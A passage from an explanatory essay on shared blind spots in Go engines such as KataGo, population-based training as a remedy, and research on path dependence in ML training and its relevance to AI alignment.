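When $d(s)$ is zero, the network's output for $s$ has no effect on the average loss. Suppose misjudged rings make up one in 100,000 positions and the value output is completely wrong on each, a squared error of 4. These positions add only 0.00004 to the average loss. A change that fixed them but raised the squared error on all other positions by 0.0001 would increase the average loss.

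The game results may not help much either. Bill Spight's "mutual blindness" can apply to rings as well as ladders. If both players misjudge a ring, it may survive unattacked, and the result then seems to confirm their mistake.

This explains why training leaves an error in place, but separate runs could still make different errors. Two things make a shared error more likely. First, Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove the weaknesses that are easy to exploit, which would leave those that a copy of the engine rarely finds. Second, as separate runs converge on similar good moves, they also avoid similar positions, where their play depends on how they generalise from the rest of their training. Networks trained on similar games can easily learn the same faulty rule, as KataGo and the vision transformer seem to have done for rings.

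The theory also supports training against a varied population, the remedy that Tseng and colleagues recommend. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a training population contains a whole Nash cluster, any new player that beats all of its members belongs to a higher cluster. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, plain self-play did much worse than several ways of training against a population. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used "exploiter" agents to find weaknesses. In Go, a population helps only if some member attacks rings, and a group of ordinary strong engines may not include such a player.

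### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, a small change early in training can determine how the finished model behaves in unfamiliar situations, whereas when it is low, training produces much the same behaviour despite such changes.

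Researchers have divided the question of whether training fixes an outcome into several smaller ones, including how much runs with different seeds vary, whether the results fall into distinct groups, and whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one. They suspect that the answers go together but say they have no proof. Results from Go and chess suggest that the answers differ even between features of one program. AlphaZero's runs split into two groups over the Ruy Lopez early in training and remained split, while their knowledge of material hardly varied. Leela Zero's way of finishing the 3-3 invasion kept changing, so a half-trained version was a poor guide to later ones.

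Hebbar and Hubinger are interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If path dependence is low, laboratories that use slightly different training procedures should get similarly aligned models. If it is high, checks on a half-trained model are more informative, because its properties tend to last. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which is true. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* likewise considers each possibility separately, because little is known about which solutions training favours.

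Readers of the 2022 post disagreed about what agreement between runs proves. One would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another replied that establishing this would require showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. The second view is stronger because replications usually compare average scores. A few runs of KataGo or Leela Zero could match in playing strength without anyone having tested how they handle a ring of stones.

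Later work also gives reasons for caution. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews studies in which language models trained from different seeds developed in broadly similar ways, but with some outlier runs and lasting effects of the seed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study with two reward objectives and three seeds for each, results differed more between seeds than between objectives. For one objective, the measured effect was −0.070 with one seed and +0.110 with another.

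*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests whether a seed that produces a robust network on one set of images also does so on another. A network counts as robust if one can prove that small changes to an image won't alter its answer. The correlation between robustness on the two sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits but as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars, so even new images of the same kind can change which network looks best.

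Engines that agree on ordinary game positions may also still disagree on positions an opponent steers them into. Suppose two Go engines choose the same move in all 10,000 positions of a random sample from normal games. We can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than 0.03% of such positions. But an opponent could repeatedly steer games into those rare positions, or into positions that never occur in normal games. Checking whether the engines agree there requires direct tests, such as Wu's ring positions or an attack trained against one engine and tried on another.
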